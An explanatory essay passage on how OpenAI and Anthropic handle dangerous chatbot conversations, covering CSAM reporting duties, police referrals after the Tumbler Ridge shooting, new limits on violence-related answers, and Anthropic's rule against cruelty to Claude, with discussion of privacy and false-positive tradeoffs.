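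When someone tries to find child sexual abuse material through ChatGPT, a new warning interrupts them, explains the consequences and directs them to help. OpenAI also deletes the flagged conversation and suspends the user's access for 24 hours, except to specialist support. Repeat offenders risk permanent removal, according to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026).

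This seems milder than the rule OpenAI described in 2025, when it said it reported every upload of abuse material and every request for it, and immediately banned the account. OpenAI may have added the warning for attempts that fall short of a clear request and kept the immediate ban for uploads. A gentler first step may deter someone who has only begun to look for such material, and it means that a person flagged by mistake loses access for a day instead of losing their account.

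Mistakes are likely because victims and offenders can use the same words. A woman who describes being sexually abused by an uncle when she was nine might trigger a screen for sexual content involving children, and it would be cruel to reply with a warning about criminal consequences. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have jointly commissioned guidance on how AI systems should respond when people disclose abuse.

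### The duty to report child sexual abuse material

Companies can choose whether to report most kinds of misuse. The main exception is child sexual abuse material. Under section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code, an online service that learns of apparent abuse material must report it to NCMEC, which makes the reports available to the police. The law doesn't require services to search for this material, so OpenAI and Anthropic scan uploads by choice, but they must report what they find.

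OpenAI files another report for urgent handling when it has evidence that abuse is continuing. If the offender uses another company's app, OpenAI notifies the developer, who can ban that user. A developer who lets a pattern of abuse persist can also lose access.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC between January and June 2026, or about 700 a day. Anthropic made 15,079 in the same period. The totals depend on how many people use each service, how many upload images and how thoroughly each company checks, so they don't show which company has the worse problem.

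The law also makes these safeguards hard to test. Possessing or creating abuse material is a crime in the United States, so OpenAI can't have testers try to get a model to produce it, even in simulated form. NCMEC gave the company controlled access to data from past cases to train and evaluate its image classifier. OpenAI has supported a bill in New York State to protect companies that do such work responsibly. Its *Child Protection Blueprint* also urges state legislatures to make clear that their laws cover AI-generated and digitally altered images.

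### When OpenAI tells the police about violence

The duty to report abuse material doesn't cover plans for a shooting, so OpenAI sets its own threshold. It notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user hasn't named a target, a weapon and a time. Staff use structured criteria to investigate the most serious cases further, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones.

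OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes alerts to parents who have linked their account to a teenager's. If the software and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm, the parents may get a notice with the information they need to keep the teenager safe, but not the conversation itself.

OpenAI loosened its criteria for telling the police about users after it decided in June 2025 not to report one. Its software had flagged a user in British Columbia for conversations about gun violence, and reviewers considered both a ban and a referral. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police because it saw no credible and imminent planning, according to a letter to the Canadian government from its vice president of global policy (O'Leary, 2026). On February 10, 2026, the user killed eight people in and around Tumbler Ridge, six of them at a school.

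The Next Web (2026) reports that about a dozen employees read the conversations and that some recommended contacting the Canadian police, but OpenAI's leaders decided against it. British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), the lawsuit alleges that a warning could have prevented the attack and that Altman was among the leaders who overruled the safety staff. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

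The automated screen correctly flagged the first account in this case. The first failure came when people had to interpret the flag, and the second came when the banned user opened another account, which OpenAI found only after the attacker's name became public. O'Leary says OpenAI would refer the first account to the police under the revised criteria.

That is a significant admission, but it doesn't establish that a referral would have saved anyone, since the attack came about eight months later. The messages are also easier to recognise as a warning in hindsight. Judging the original threshold fairly would require knowing how many users had written similar things and harmed nobody, and O'Leary's letter doesn't include that number.

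### More than 200 referrals

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, or a little more than two a day. In the first half of the year, it reported to NCMEC about 300 times as often.

OpenAI says its referrals to law enforcement are helping to disrupt violent plots, but the number of referrals alone can't show this. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no figure for earlier quarters, no list of countries and no count of arrests or charges. A rise in referrals could mean more danger, better detection or a lower threshold for referral.

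The company linked to news reports of two cases. In one, a Brazilian farmer was accused of using ChatGPT to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man was released on August 13 after 54 days in custody, with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He must have entered custody around June 20, so this referral can't be one of the 200 from the third quarter. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

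OpenAI announced several new restrictions on the same day, which Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) sets out:

- ChatGPT gives less detail about past mass attacks and the people who committed them, even if the information is available elsewhere. It won't reconstruct an attack or explain how the attacker obtained weapons.
- If a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, it answers more cautiously when information could be misused.
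- If a user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone, ChatGPT can end the chat. After several such endings, OpenAI may pause the account.
- Teenagers get less practical information about weapons and security systems, even if they show no sign of violent intent.

The limits on answers about past attacks apply whatever the user's age or reason for asking, so a historian comparing two massacres gets the same limited answer as someone who admires the killers. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people can still ask how attacks affected victims and communities, and how to spot warning signs.

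By ending chats automatically, OpenAI can act before any reviewer has read them. This could interrupt someone who is working himself up to an attack, but it could also cut off a frightened user who keeps returning to violent thoughts because he doesn't want to act on them. OpenAI hasn't defined the warning signs, and it didn't report in its announcement how often the software misclassifies one kind of user as the other.

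### Anthropic's rule against cruelty to its models

Claude can end conversations too, and Anthropic now relies on this to enforce a rule against mistreating its models. The *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), in force since November 12, prohibits "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards them. Most of the update clarifies older rules, including those on fake accounts and political influence campaigns.

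Anthropic intends its new rule against cruelty to Claude for extreme cases, in which a user is repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) lists exemptions for ordinary frustration, pushback, dark creative themes, and testing and research. A programmer can still swear at Claude for breaking his code, for example, and a novelist can have it write a torture scene.

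In August 2025, Anthropic gave two Claude models the ability to end conversations, as part of its work on whether models have welfare that deserves protection. Claude is supposed to use it only as a last resort, after refusals and attempts to change the subject have failed, and not if the user may be in danger or may endanger someone else.

The company's reason for the rule is that it is "highly uncertain" about the moral status of Claude and similar models, according to a statement quoted in *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot* (Kimmins, 2026). If cruelty might harm a model, a rule that barely burdens users may be worth having. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, and Pope Leo XIV both reject the idea that AI could be conscious, and on their view the rule protects nobody. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026)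 describes a wider backlash over users' control of the product and whether to treat software like a person.

Even people who accept the aim may wonder how Anthropic can apply it. Fifty insults from a researcher testing Claude's reactions could look the same as fifty from someone who enjoys sending them, because the text may not show the purpose. Mistaking the researcher for an abuser hardly matters if the researcher only has to open a new chat. It would matter much more if Anthropic suspended the account, which its policy allows for violations in general. Goa notes that the company hasn't published how often Claude ends conversations, so outsiders can't check whether Claude does this only in extreme cases.

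### Whether companies should read and report conversations

Tumbler Ridge is the obvious argument for reading conversations and telling the police. A company may be the only one to know that a user is planning an attack, and banning the account doesn't protect the intended victims. A ban may even leave the company unable to monitor the user it is most worried about. In child abuse cases, a report can lead the police to a child who can't ask for help.

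The first objection is privacy. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and worst thoughts, often because they don't want another person to know. Even the better of the two screens in the election example above would have reviewers read about 5,000 innocent conversations a day.

Reviewers can also report the wrong person. Suppose they examine 10,000 flagged accounts, 10 of which belong to people planning an attack, and judge 99% of each group correctly. They would probably report all 10, along with about 100 people who weren't planning one. A visit from an officer might clear up the mistake in a few minutes, but being confronted by armed police or held in custody for weeks could do lasting damage.

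Knowing that someone may be reading could also discourage the people who most need to talk. A man troubled by thoughts of hurting his baby might describe them to a chatbot, which could persuade him to see a doctor. But if he expects a visit from the police, he may tell nobody. This effect is hard to measure because the conversations it prevents leave no record.

If reviewers apply it well, a threshold of imminent and credible risk excludes people who are merely angry, morbid or writing fiction. But OpenAI did not report the Tumbler Ridge account because it judged that the account did not meet that threshold. The more flexible the criteria become, the more harmless people will be reported.

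Companies can also store less of what users write. Anthropic's 30-day limit on stored conversations from its most capable models, described earlier, reduces what an employee, a hacker or a government could later obtain. Early deletion also has a disadvantage for users, who can't use a deleted conversation to show that they were misunderstood.

It is similarly difficult to decide how much of a conversation to give the authorities. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer complains that OpenAI gave investigators only his client's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The replies might show whether the man was writing a story or whether the model had encouraged him, but including them means disclosing more of a private exchange. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports that when British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, announced the lawsuit, she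 accused OpenAI of disclosing too little.

Appeals are an adequate remedy for bans, because OpenAI reviews them and restores the account if the user wins. They are little help against a referral to the police, because the user may learn of it only when the police arrive, and OpenAI cannot reverse an arrest.

Transparency reports could show outsiders whether the system is fair, but current ones mostly count actions. OpenAI's figures for the first half of 2026 include 146 government requests for the content of users' data, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests. In the next three months, the referrals OpenAI made on its own initiative outnumbered the government requests for content from the previous six months.

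OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, beginning in early 2027. Rijo points out that OpenAI hasn't committed to including the number of bans, the number of chats that ChatGPT ends, or a breakdown of referrals by country. The most useful figures would be the share of referrals that the police found groundless and the share of bans that OpenAI reversed on appeal. The police may never tell OpenAI which referrals they found groundless, but OpenAI could calculate the share of reversed bans from its own records.
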